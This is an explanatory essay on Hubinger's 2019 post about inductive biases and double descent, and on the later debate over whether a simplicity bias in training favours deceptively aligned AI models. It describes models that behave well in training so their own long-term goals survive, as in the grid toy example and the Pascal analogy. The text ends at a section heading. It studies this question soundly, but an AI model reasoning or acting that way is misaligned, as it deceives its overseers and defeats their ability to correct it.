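# "Inductive biases stick around" and the argument from simplicity to deceptive alignment

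## Hubinger's 2019 argument that larger networks can be simpler

"Inductive biases stick around" is a short essay by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 18 December 2019. It discusses why training a neural network yields one model when many others would fit the same data equally well. Hubinger argued that training keeps favouring simple models however large networks become, and that a larger network can, in one sense, be simpler than a smaller one. In 2022 he used related ideas in a longer argument that a bias towards simplicity makes training likely to produce AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

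That longer argument depends on three claims: that inductive biases still matter in large networks, that these biases favour short descriptions, and that short descriptions favour deception. A reader can accept the first and reject the other two. The 2019 essay is mostly about large networks, partly about simplicity, and hardly about deception.

### The basic concepts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers usually set the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly measures the network's error on a batch of data and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process arrive at one of these settings rather than another.

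Hubinger gave an example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Developers train a model to reach the end of small mazes, and a green arrow marks the end of each. A model that heads for the end and a model that heads for the arrow earn identical scores in training, so inductive bias determines which one the developers get. If the developers then put the arrow in the middle of a bigger maze, the two models go to different places.

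A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards simpler models, but which models count as simpler depends on the measure of simplicity. One measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies an algorithm. The idealised form of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity. Another measure is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Much of what follows depends on the difference between description length and norm.

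In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for actions that serve some objective, called its mesa-objective. One reason they gave to expect this was that mesa-optimizers are simple, compressed policies, in the sense that they have short descriptions. A list of every turn through a long, complicated maze has a long description, while a general procedure for finding a path through any maze has a fairly short one. A training process that favours short programs might therefore produce a model that can solve all mazes, even if it only ever trained on one. They also noted that a speed bias, meaning an inductive bias towards algorithms that need less computation when run, should work against mesa-optimizers because search is slow.

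A mesa-objective can differ from the objective that developers train for. The worst case in the paper is the deceptively aligned model, or schemer, which behaves well in training only because doing so serves a different, long-term goal of its own. The paper gives a toy example in which a model moves on a grid for five episodes, and SGD can change it only after each of the first two. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the model's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B in the remaining episodes, it reaches B three times. A model that understands its situation therefore achieves more of its own objective by behaving well until training ends.

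The compression argument for mesa-optimizers assumes that training favours short descriptions. If that preference faded as networks and datasets grew, the argument would fail for the systems that safety researchers worry about most. Hubinger cited double descent as evidence that the preference does not fade.

### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that error on new data (test error) will fall and then rise as models grow, because a model with few parameters misses real patterns and one with many also fits the noise in its training data. But practitioners kept finding that bigger networks did better. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, combined both observations in one curve, which they named double descent. Test error falls, climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again.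 The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model is just large enough, or has trained just long enough, to fit its training data almost perfectly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades, at least to work by Manfred Opper.

Belkin and colleagues showed the curve on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using two-layer networks, ensembles of decision trees, and random Fourier features, which are in effect a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values. With 10,000 training images, the random-feature model performed worst at 10,000 features, where it had no predictive ability. With many more features, it outperformed the best small model.

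Past the threshold every model fits the training data perfectly, so fit cannot explain why the larger ones do better. Belkin and colleagues proposed that a larger class of functions contains more exact fits, including smoother ones with smaller norm, and that smoothness happens to suit real data. In a demonstration with ten data points, the (rescaled) norm fell from about 695 for a curve built from 40 random features to about 159 for one built from 4,000, which also looked smoother. The researchers built this preference into the random-feature models by choosing the smallest-norm solution whenever several fitted equally well. For networks trained by SGD, they conjectured a bias toward small norms, and their results were consistent with it.

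Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the finding to networks closer to everyday use: ResNets and plainer convolutional networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, and transformers that translate German into English and English into French. They measured complexity by the largest number of examples a training procedure can fit with almost no error, rather than by the number of parameters, and called this *effective model complexity*. They hypothesized that performance on new data can suffer when this number is close to the number of training examples.

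There are several ways to cross that region. Widening the network while holding the data fixed gives the curve that Belkin and colleagues had drawn. Training one large network for longer also makes test error drop, rise as training error nears zero, and drop again, so extra training can repair overfitting. Adding data is different because fitting more examples takes a bigger network, which raises the network size at which the threshold falls. For transformers of certain sizes, going from 4,000 to 18,000 training samples raised the test loss, because networks that had been well past the threshold were now close to it.

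The peaks were highest when the researchers added label noise by giving some of the training examples (often 10 or 20 per cent) random wrong labels. Without label noise, ResNets on CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau, though a peak still appeared on CIFAR-100 and in translation. Nakkiran and colleagues' intuition was that effectively only one model fits the training data at the threshold, and forcing it to fit wrong labels as well disrupts its overall structure. A larger network has many exact fits, and SGD can find one that fits the noisy labels and still does well on new data. They left the full mechanism as an open problem and noted that many of the peaks vanish if developers stop training at the best moment.

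### A worked example

A linear regression with two weights shows the mechanism and is small enough to check by hand. The example below comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who used it in the Alignment Newsletter to explain a paper on linear models that shares its lead author with *Deep Double Descent*.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). There are two training examples. The input (−1, 3) should have the label 2, but noise makes it 3. The input (0, 1) should have the label 1, but noise makes it 0. An exact fit has to satisfy

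−w₁ + 3w₂ = 3 and w₂ = 0,

and the only solution is (−3, 0). With two equations and two unknowns, the model sits exactly on the interpolation threshold and has no choice about how to fit the noise. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, assumes independent, normally distributed inputs of unit variance, and then the expected extra error on new data is simply the squared distance between the fitted and the true weights. Here that is (−3 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² = 17.

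We can now add a third feature that is unrelated to the label, so the true weights are (1, 1, 0). Its values in the two examples are 2 and 0. The first equation becomes −w₁ + 3w₂ + 2w₃ = 3, the second still gives w₂ = 0, and infinitely many weight vectors fit both examples exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, because every step is a combination of the training inputs. That solution is (−0.6, 0, 1.2), and its squared distance from the true weights is 1.6² + 1² + 1.2² = 5.

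Adding a useless feature therefore cut the error from 17 to 5. The values 2 and 0 were chosen to show this effect. With 10 and 3 instead, the error would rise slightly, to about 17.3. The larger model is simpler only in that its weights have a smaller norm (the squared norm fell from 9 to 1.8).

Nakkiran's general formula describes the same thing at scale. With n examples, d weights (n below d), true weights β and noise variance σ², the expected extra error is approximately

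(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ² n/(d − n).

The first term shrinks as n increases, while the second grows without bound as n approaches d. With 1,000 weights, a β of norm 1 and σ = 0.1, the extra error is about 0.19 at 900 examples and about 10 at 999. When n exceeds d, the extra error is instead σ²/(n/d − 1), which falls to 0.01 by 2,000 examples.

### From double descent to simplicity

Hubinger first wrote about these results on 6 December 2019, in *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*. He argued that SGD's inductive biases hardly affect the outcome at the threshold, where few exact fits are available, but determine it past the threshold, where there are many. He took this as strong evidence that modern machine learning works because of implicit biases towards simplicity and speed. He also quoted Belkin and colleagues' explanation, but left out their statement that the relevant bias is smoothness, as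 measured by a norm. That leaves Occam's razor and the word "simpler", which a reader coming from *Risks from Learned Optimization* will naturally take to mean description length.

Other researchers had argued that a search for the shortest program or the smallest circuit that does a job can find one with harmful aims of its own. In the post's only sentence on deception, Hubinger suggested that strong simplicity and speed biases could favour deceptive alignment for the same reason.

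*Inductive biases stick around* followed twelve days later, after Shah asked Hubinger at the NeurIPS conference why he thought double descent was so important. Hubinger set out to oppose a conclusion he had heard people draw from Bayesian statistics, that inductive biases, which play the part of a prior in training, would stop mattering as datasets and networks grew. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data, and weights it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. With enough data, the likelihood outweighs the prior, as long as the prior did not rule out the truth from the start.

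Hubinger thought this was quite wrong, and his reason is the strongest part of the post. Past the interpolation threshold, all the models have zero training error, so the larger ones can't do better on new data by fitting the training data better. He therefore credited the whole gain to the implicit prior that comes from the architecture and SGD. (Double descent occurs even when developers add no explicit penalty on complexity.) The worked example supports him, but it also shows that the gain comes from the bias and a wider choice of candidates together. The bias towards small norm was the same with two weights as with three, but with two weights there was only one candidate.

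Shah objected in the comments that the opposing belief confuses two kinds of growth. Training a network of fixed size on more data should weaken the influence of inductive bias, while training a larger network on fixed data should strengthen it, because more models fit the same data. Double descent is consistent with both claims. It therefore supports Hubinger's view about network size, but doesn't settle what happens when developers increase size and data together, as they generally do.

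Hubinger then sketched how double descent could arise even for a Bayesian. In his sketch, a class of hypotheses grows during training, and the most probable hypothesis is selected at each step. At first the growing class supplies hypotheses that fit better and better, which he called "likelihood descent". Near the threshold, the selected hypotheses fit noise. Past it, the fit cannot improve, but the growing class supplies exact fits with higher and higher prior probability, which he called "prior descent". The regression example illustrates this later stage. The old solution still exists in the larger model, as (−3, 0, 0), but a prior that favours small weights assigns a higher probability to (−0.6, 0, 1.2).

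Shah pointed out that a real Bayesian uses the prior from the beginning, and so might never fit noisy data perfectly. Hubinger agreed about the Bayesian case, but replied that current training plausibly gives too little weight to its implicit prior compared with fitting the data. With this reply the sketch still works, but it depends on a further assumption about how SGD behaves.

The post restricts its claim about simplicity to models with zero training error. Hubinger wrote that larger models can certainly be more complex than smaller ones when training error is above zero. Inductive biases still matter for such models, especially after few training steps, when the data have had little time to shape the model. He expected these biases to matter little only right at the threshold where training error first reaches zero.

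Hubinger suspected that larger networks would be simpler than smaller ones if one could count only their "essential complexity" and ignore the random noise in their weights. He said that they are not simpler by parameter count, and he did not think they have lower Kolmogorov complexity either, because a full description would have to reproduce the noise, and there is a lot of it. The post doesn't define essential complexity or say how to measure it, so in 2019 this was a guess. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* later gave it some support, reporting that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible than smaller ones with a similar training error.

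Hubinger's step from "generalizes better" to "simpler" rests on an assumption he stated openly. In the main text he wrote that the conclusion follows if one accepts that SGD's inductive biases are approximately simplicity. In a footnote he added that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, then by Occam's razor it must be the simpler one. This takes Occam's razor as given and infers simplicity from better generalization. But any bias that suited the data would produce the same second descent, whether or not it favoured simplicity. In the regression example the bias favours small norm, and the better solution, (−0.6, 0, 1.2), is if anything longer to write down than the worse one, (−3, 0).

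John Maxwell, another commenter, made this point more generally. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth, and rounding off a network's weights shortens its description without making it smoother. He wrote that the case for mesa-optimizers is about description length, so if SGD favours smoothness, it is unclear why SGD should find them. Double descent alone cannot show which of the two SGD favours, because the curve looks the same whether simplicity is measured by smoothness or by description length.

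Hubinger's core claim is that if two models perfectly fit the same dataset, the larger one is simpler. The post's last sentence originally said that larger models generalize better because they are "actually simpler". After Matthew Barnett, also in the comments, asked whether a person's concept of a dog must then be simpler than an image classifier's, Hubinger restated the claim in this narrower form and reworded the sentence to say that larger models *can* generalize better by being simpler as well as by fitting the data better. A person learns from far more data than a classifier does, so the claim doesn't cover Barnett's comparison.

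Hubinger used this argument in AI safety only to defend the case for mesa-optimizers. If they are simple, compressed policies, and if simplicity still matters in large networks, then larger networks are no reason to stop expecting them. The post does not argue about which objectives such models would have or whether they would hide them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had already suggested that a deceptively aligned model might have a shorter description than one with the training objective built in, since it can infer that objective from its surroundings instead of storing it. Hubinger did not take up that suggestion in December 2019. He made the full case for deception in 2022.

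## The argument that a bias towards simplicity favours deceptive models

Hubinger made that case in a talk that he first gave at the AI company Anthropic and later posted as an edited transcript titled *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He asked how likely ordinary training is to produce a deceptively aligned model. Such a model does as well in training as an aligned one, so inductive bias determines which one developers get.

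### What the argument assumes

Hubinger assumed training environments so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. He gave the example of an agent trained to collect a gold coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin around would fix that. If developers keep finding and fixing such cases, every model that still does well must understand the objective, so simple misunderstanding can no longer cause failures. The remaining question is why a model acts on its understanding.

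Hubinger also assumed low path dependence, meaning that the final model depends little on the route training took. Every run on the same data then ends in much the same model, the one that the inductive biases favour most among those that fit the data. He leaned slightly towards this picture, but he thought the truth could lie anywhere between low and high path dependence, and he made a separate argument for the case where it is high.

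In that case, he expected SGD to improve a model's understanding of the world and its rough early goals at the same time, so the model would understand the training process before its goals were right. The quickest improvement would then be to make those goals long-term, because a model with long-term goals would work out for itself that it should do well in training. Perfecting the goals would take many steps with diminishing returns.

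Simplicity does its work in the low path-dependence case.

### Three classes of model

Hubinger compared three classes of model that all understand the objective and perform perfectly in training. He explained them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which God wants people to follow the Bible.

Jesus Christ follows the Bible because he already wants exactly what God wants. Similarly, an *internally aligned* model has the training objective built into it. Martin Luther follows the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says, and he studies it to find out what that is. A *corrigibly aligned* model likewise contains a pointer to the objective and learns the content from its knowledge of the world. Blaise Pascal, who represents the deceptively aligned model, follows the Bible to stay out of hell and would rather be doing mathematics.

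A pointer can pick out the wrong thing. A duckling, for example, follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother. If it sees a human first, learning more about ducks later won't redirect it. A deceptive model doesn't have this problem, because it acts on its best current guess about what training rewards.

Hubinger then counted the members of each class. There is essentially one Christ, because only one objective matches God's exactly. There are several Luthers, because there are several equivalent ways to point at the same text. There are a huge number of Pascals, because almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to behave well for now. He treated these counts as a first measure of simplicity. If one in 2^k possible models belongs to a class, it takes k bits to narrow the models down to that class, so larger classes take fewer bits.

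In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope opened a separate dispute over whether a count like this supports any conclusion about training. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), drew a narrower distinction between how easy it is to land somewhere in the class, which the count measures, and the description length of any one model in it. In a town of a thousand suspects, establishing that the murderer is a man takes about one bit of evidence, while establishing that he has brown hair and a dog takes many more. The evidence needed depends on how many suspects fit the description, not on how complicated any of them is.

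### Why only the deceptive goal stays cheap

Hubinger's more concrete version avoids this problem by comparing the description lengths of individual models. He divided a model into a world model, which holds its knowledge, an optimization procedure, which finds ways to achieve a goal, and a mesa-objective, which supplies the goal. Roughly,

length(model) = length(world model) + length(optimization procedure) + length(mesa-objective).

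All three classes need the same knowledge and the same ability to plan, so the first two terms cancel in a comparison. Hubinger compared only the simplest mesa-objective in each class. A simplicity prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so he expected the shortest member to approximate the whole class fairly well.

An internally aligned model has to specify the entire training objective, while a corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to it. But the pointer has to pick out the right thing in every situation that training can produce. "Whatever the head of the company says" fails if training includes a case where the head misspeaks. More complicated objectives leave more room for such errors, so Hubinger expected the pointer to become more complex as well.

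The deceptive model needs only a goal that extends beyond training, and it can have the shortest such goal, for example acquiring gold coins forever. It works out the training objective from its world model as it runs. If the developers make the objective twice as complicated, the deceptive model's goal stays the same length.

Suppose the shortest long-term goal takes 20 bits. If the training objective takes 15 bits, the internally aligned model is 5 bits shorter than the deceptive one, but if the objective takes 1,000 bits, the internally aligned model is 980 bits longer. The argument therefore predicts deception only for complicated objectives, and Hubinger accepted this. He guessed that models trained only to predict text would not be deceptive, because prediction is a fairly simple goal, and he was more worried about later training towards something like human approval. In the comments,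 he put the chance of deceptively aligned models at about 80 per cent if the first AI powerful enough to transform the world comes from reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments, and at about 30 per cent if it comes from language modelling. He asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously.

### Speed bias and double descent

Deception takes extra computation. An internally aligned model acts on its objective directly, and a corrigibly aligned one only has to look up what its pointer refers to. A deceptive model whose objective is to get gold coins must first reason that doing well in training will help it get them. A bias towards speed would therefore disfavour deceptive models, which gave Hubinger some hope, though not much.

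The main reason Hubinger gave for doubting it is double descent. If developers imposed an extreme speed bias by choosing the smallest network that fits the data exactly, that network would sit at the interpolation threshold, where test error peaks. He showed this peak with curves for language models on a translation task.

His reason was that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior, so a model generalizes worse the further it departs from simplicity. Because developers want models that generalize well, he predicted that they would move away from speed and towards simplicity, giving up the one bias in his analysis that works against deception.

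The curve is weaker evidence than this suggests. The smallest network is the fastest, but it also has the fewest weights, so it is the simplest by one obvious measure. The peak counts against that kind of simplicity as much as it counts against speed. The curve also doesn't test a milder speed bias, where developers use a large network and prefer those of its many exact fits that need less computation. One commenter on the talk thought some bias of this kind was unavoidable, since computation is scarce and a faster algorithm can do more with the same amount.

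Hubinger also considered a milder version, which rewards low average computation instead of capping the maximum. He expected a model under this pressure to skip deceptive reasoning on easy inputs, but deception might still be the easiest way to a good answer on hard inputs, which need long reasoning anyway. He also doubted that such a bias would generalize well.

A listener asked Hubinger whether he would be more optimistic if double descent turned out to be easy to remove. He replied that double descent is only evidence about inductive biases, so removing it might leave the biases as they were. In his view, double descent occurs because growing a network makes new models available in a different order from the one in which SGD prefers them. He predicted that it would disappear if researchers could make models available in order of simplicity, because the first model to fit the data exactly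 would then also be the best one. To test this, they would first have to choose a measure of simplicity.

In 2024 he went further, in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Asked why a simplicity bias should make networks with more parameters generalize better, he answered that larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias. A larger network can run algorithms that need more computation, so fewer algorithms are ruled out for being too slow, and simplicity has more influence on which one is learned. He added that if Occam's razor is right, a learning algorithm generalizes exactly as well as it approximates a simplicity prior, so larger networks must approximate that prior better because they generalize better. Like his 2019 footnote, this argument infers simplicity from good generalization, and it has the same weakness.

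### How later texts took up the 2019 post

The 2022 talk reuses double descent but doesn't link to *Inductive biases stick around*. About twenty other posts and comments do, including two comments from the debate under Belrose and Pope's essay, dated 29 February and 4 March 2024. The 4 March comment also links to the 2022 talk. In that debate, the 2019 argument was used to defend the idea that simplicity still governs large networks.

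Mark Xu's earlier *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020), which grew partly out of conversations with Hubinger, already contains the three classes, the Bible analogy and the count. It concludes that SGD may well favour deception. But when Xu considered SGD's inductive biases, he found, unlike Hubinger, that a preference for short descriptions slightly favours corrigibly aligned models.

Xu reached this conclusion by adding up what each model has to store. Every model that understands its training has one copy of the training objective in its world model. An internally aligned model stores a second copy as its goal, while a corrigibly aligned model stores a pointer to the first copy. A deceptive model stores whatever goal it had by the time it understood enough to deceive. Xu expected this goal to resemble the training objective and be about as complicated, which would make the pointer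 the shortest of the three.

Xu granted that a deceptive model with an extremely simple goal would be shorter still, but he saw no plausible path for SGD to reach it. So he and Hubinger disagree about where the deceptive model's goal comes from. If the model inherits its goal from earlier training, the goal is about as complicated as the training objective, and the deceptive model has no advantage in length. Hubinger's argument works only if SGD finds the simplest long-term goal regardless of the model's earlier goal, so it depends on low path dependence.

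### Extra machinery and shared knowledge

One objection, which a listener raised with Hubinger, is that a deceptive model must be more complex than an aligned one because it has its own goal and also has to model the training process. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not a longer description. What the developers want appears in the model's activations (the temporary values it computes as it runs), and the weights don't have to specify it as a goal.

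This answer works if the model has one general planner that can reason towards any goal. Carlsmith doubted that models will be organized so neatly. If a model plans using a collection of more specialized skills, it might need separate parameters to reason about the value of high reward, or about when it would be safe to stop cooperating. In a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he wrote that the extra thinking that scheming requires seemed to him more important than the simpler goals it allows.

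Another objection relies on Hubinger's assumption that every model understands the training objective. A commenter on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* pointed out that a deceptive model must then contain a full specification of that objective, or it couldn't pretend to pursue it. An aligned model can point to the same specification as its goal instead of storing it twice. The deceptive model is then simpler only by the difference in length between two pointers, one to the training objective and one to some simpler thing in the world, rather than by the length of the whole objective.

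In the illustration above, the 1,000 bits would drop to the number needed to point at something the model already knows. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and his co-authors accepted in 2023 that what matters is how much a goal adds to the description of a model that already has a good world model. Hubinger can still reply that a correct pointer is hard to specify, but the argument then needs an estimate of how hard.

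### How many bits?

Carlsmith made two estimates, the first of which was how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept from scratch. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model's capacity, so leaving one out of the goal can save no more than that.

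Pointing at a concept that the model already has should take far fewer bits. Carlsmith imagined the concepts stored in a numbered database, where a goal could be an instruction to pursue whatever is at a given location. Lower-numbered locations would take fewer bits to write down. Deception has an advantage here because it lets SGD choose any suitable goal with a low number, while the training objective's number is fixed and may be higher.

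Suppose the database holds 2^50 concepts, about a million billion. A different string of 50 bits is enough to label each one, so under an efficient encoding the average label is no longer than 50 bits. If the training objective takes an average label, and each bit takes one parameter, then deception saves at most 50 parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, this is one twenty-billionth of its capacity. Carlsmith concluded that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small. (The estimate treats the training objective as a single concept. If a model had to assemble it from ten, the cost could be ten times as high.)

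A simplicity prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit, regardless of the model's capacity. A difference of 50 bits, though tiny as a share of capacity, therefore means odds of 2^50 to 1, or about a million billion to one, in favour of the shorter model. So the same estimate can make deception's advantage negligible or overwhelming, depending on how strongly SGD weights simplicity.

The argument depends on how strong the bias is. Suppose the probability of a model is proportional to 2^(−λL), where L is its description length in bits and λ is the strength of the bias. A strict simplicity prior has λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, a model that is 50 bits shorter than another is favoured by odds of 2^5, or 32 to 1. At λ = 0.01, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, and many other influences on training could outweigh a preference that small.

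The likely value of λ depends on why SGD would be biased towards simple models. Carlsmith finds it most compelling that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other uses, which improves performance. Fifty spare parameters out of a trillion would barely improve performance, so on this account λ is close to zero for goals. If SGD is instead biased towards simple functions regardless of performance, as some experiments suggest, λ could be larger. Carlsmith also raised a doubt about this possibility. A simplicity bias helps a model learn about the world because patterns in the world tend to be simple. A goal doesn't describe anything, so there is no true goal that the bias would help the model find. SGD might still favour simple goals as a by-product of a general simplicity bias, but SGD's success at prediction gives no direct reason to expect this.

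Hubinger also expressed the problem in bits. He described developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning the amount of selection they would have to add to make training favour an aligned model. Ten bits would be fairly good news, since methods such as ensembling (combining several models) might provide the required factor of about a thousand. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training fundamentally. He said it was unclear where the true figure lies, though he would be surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in either direction. Carlsmith's 50 bits is much closer to ten than to 10,000, but it is still far more than the two bits or so that Hubinger expected developers to gain from giving feedback on a model's written reasoning.

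### Goals unrelated to training

Carlsmith also asked what goals the argument predicts. If SGD selects very strongly for simple goals, and the path training takes doesn't matter, then it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal, whatever the model was trained to do. Suppose that goal is to maximize the amount of hydrogen in the universe. A model trained entirely on collecting gold coins should then end up pursuing hydrogen instead. Carlsmith was sceptical of this prediction, and noted that most stories about schemers give them goals with some link to their training, such as getting gold things for all time.

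A defender could restore the gold example by saying that whatever matters in training becomes simpler for the model to represent or pursue. But the same effect would make aligned goals simpler too, because few things matter more in training than the training objective.

Strong selection for simplicity also weakens a model's motive to deceive. A schemer behaves well in training so that its goal will survive. In the high path-dependence case, Hubinger expected the goal to survive, because once a model does well whatever its goal is, almost nothing in training pushes SGD to change that goal. But if SGD keeps pushing every goal towards the simplest one, a model with any other long-term goal will lose it even if it behaves well. In discussion with Carlsmith, Hubinger replied that such a model might behave well anyway, on the chance that it is the one the inductive biases favour. Carlsmith was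 unconvinced, since a model that can tell its goal is not the simplest would know that the biases don't favour it.

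## Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments, and the replies

Belrose and Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on 27 February 2024. A counting argument infers that training will probably produce a model with some property because more of the possible models have that property. Their main example, taken from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so other things equal we should expect SGD to select a schemer. This argument resembles Hubinger's count of Pascals.

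Carlsmith described this strict version without endorsing it. He preferred a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope thought both versions failed for the same reason.

### The parallel argument for overfitting

Belrose and Pope's main objection is a parody of the counting argument, using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do anything on inputs outside its training set. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalize, so we should expect SGD to produce networks that overfit.

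Belrose and Pope worked this through for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Fixing the answers to the 992 training problems leaves 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions that fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is addition. Belrose and Pope calculated that roughly one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right.

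If SGD picked at random from these functions, no network would learn to add. In practice, networks do generalize to problems they haven't seen, and wider networks usually generalize better, even though they can represent more of the bad functions. Training can also produce the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new data, and found such networks close to the ones that SGD normally finds.

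So SGD does not choose uniformly among the functions that fit the training data. The implication for scheming is less clear. An overfitted network fails on held-out examples, which developers routinely check, but a schemer would pass. One commenter similarly argued that developers choose architectures for their scores on such tests, and that scheming is compatible with a good score. The success of deep learning is therefore strong evidence that SGD avoids overfitting, but much weaker evidence that it avoids schemers.

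Carlsmith replied with an analogy. If Bob seeks out a Mexican restaurant in a city with many more Chinese ones, we learn something about his taste, but we don't learn that counting restaurants is a useless way to guess where a stranger will eat. Similarly, the lack of overfitting might be evidence that SGD's inductive biases also disfavour schemers, but that is a claim about SGD's biases and needs its own argument.

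### Indifference and goals

Belrose and Pope traced the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They argued that it holds for coins and dice only because people make them that way. Even for dice, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If every orientation in space were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. If the only outcomes are that an event happens or that it doesn't, any event has a probability of one half. Likewise, an AI system looks almost certain to be a schemer if we list every possible goal, but has even odds of being one if we list only "schemer" and "not a schemer".

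The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that we may apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others, which avoids some of these paradoxes. If an AI's goal were a separate inner part that caused its behaviour, this rule would allow us to count goals but not behaviours, and the overfitting parody would no longer apply. Belrose and Pope rejected that picture of goals, arguing that a network learns many habits that depend on context and that a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

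Belrose and Pope gave the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for several operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it would not make the system plot against lawyers. They concluded that having an inner score to maximize doesn't make a system pursue that score cleverly in the outside world. Critics replied that people scheme whether or not their brains keep goals in a separate part, so rejecting the idea of such a part cannot rule out scheming.

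### Simplicity as another name for probability

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also criticizes the argument from simplicity. If "simple" means "has a short description", then how simple a hypothesis is depends on the language used to describe it. An efficient language gives likely things short descriptions, so simpler hypotheses are more likely in that language. But we have to know what is likely before we can choose such a language. "Simple" then just means "likely", and our intuitions about which goals sound simple are no evidence about SGD.

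Carlsmith calls this empty sense "trivial simplicity". In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a part of his report, he distinguishes two measures with more content. One is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python, which is close to description length and still depends somewhat on the language. The other is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. On either measure, "SGD favours simple models" could be false, so the objection works only against people who don't say what they mean by simple.

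Belrose and Pope parodied this argument too. In the parody, simplicity should favour overfitting because, outside the training set, an overfitted network can do something very simple, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalizes must do something complicated. This parody is weaker than the first because it leaves out the information needed to memorize the training set. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits (each is one of 19,999 possibilities, or about 14.3 bits). A program for addition needs far fewer, so addition is simpler when measured over the whole function.

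They also held that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming, and concluded that the chance of it emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. One commenter, who also disliked many of the older arguments, put the chance at about 25 per cent.

### Hubinger's reply: count programs, not functions

Hubinger replied in the comments that the essay rebutted a cruder argument than his own. He thought a counting argument could be sound if it counted programs or weight settings. The essay's parody counts functions, so it counts addition only once, even though a huge number of different programs perform addition.

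He illustrated this with data points that lie on a straight line. A learner could learn the line, or it could memorize each point and output anything elsewhere. Many programs produce the line, even though there seems to be one way to learn it and a vast number of ways to memorize the points. Anyone can write more of these programs by taking the shortest one and adding comments or other junk that changes nothing.

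Some made-up numbers show how the count comes out. Suppose that the line takes 20 bits and memorizing the points takes 200. A simplicity prior then gives the line a weight of 2^−20. A memorizing program also needs, say, k bits to specify what it does on new inputs. There are 2^k ways to fill in those bits, and each resulting program has a weight of 2^−(200+k). Together they weigh

2^k × 2^−(200+k) = 2^−200.

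The number of memorizing programs cancels out, so the line is favoured by 2^180 to 1, or about 10^54 to 1, whether there are a thousand of them or 2^1,000.

Counting strings gives the same answer. Of all strings of 1,000 bits, 2^980 begin with the program for the line and 2^800 begin with the one that memorizes. If every string is equally likely and the computer ignores whatever follows a complete program, the line is far more likely, so indifference between strings still predicts generalization. Belrose objected that a preference for short programs is a substantial assumption and should not be called indifference. Hubinger replied that the preference follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Belrose knew this derivation but still rejected the label "indifference", and she allowed that this part of the dispute might be about words.

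The cancellation does need a strong bias. Suppose SGD's preference for short descriptions were a tenth as strong as a simplicity prior's (λ = 0.1 in the earlier formula). The line would then have a weight of 2^−2 and the memorizing programs a combined weight of 2^(0.9k − 20), so the memorizing programs would outweigh the line once k passed 20. In the addition example, k is more than a billion. If SGD weights functions by description length at all, it must do so at close to full strength for networks to generalize, though it might still treat goals differently.

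### The same sum for goals

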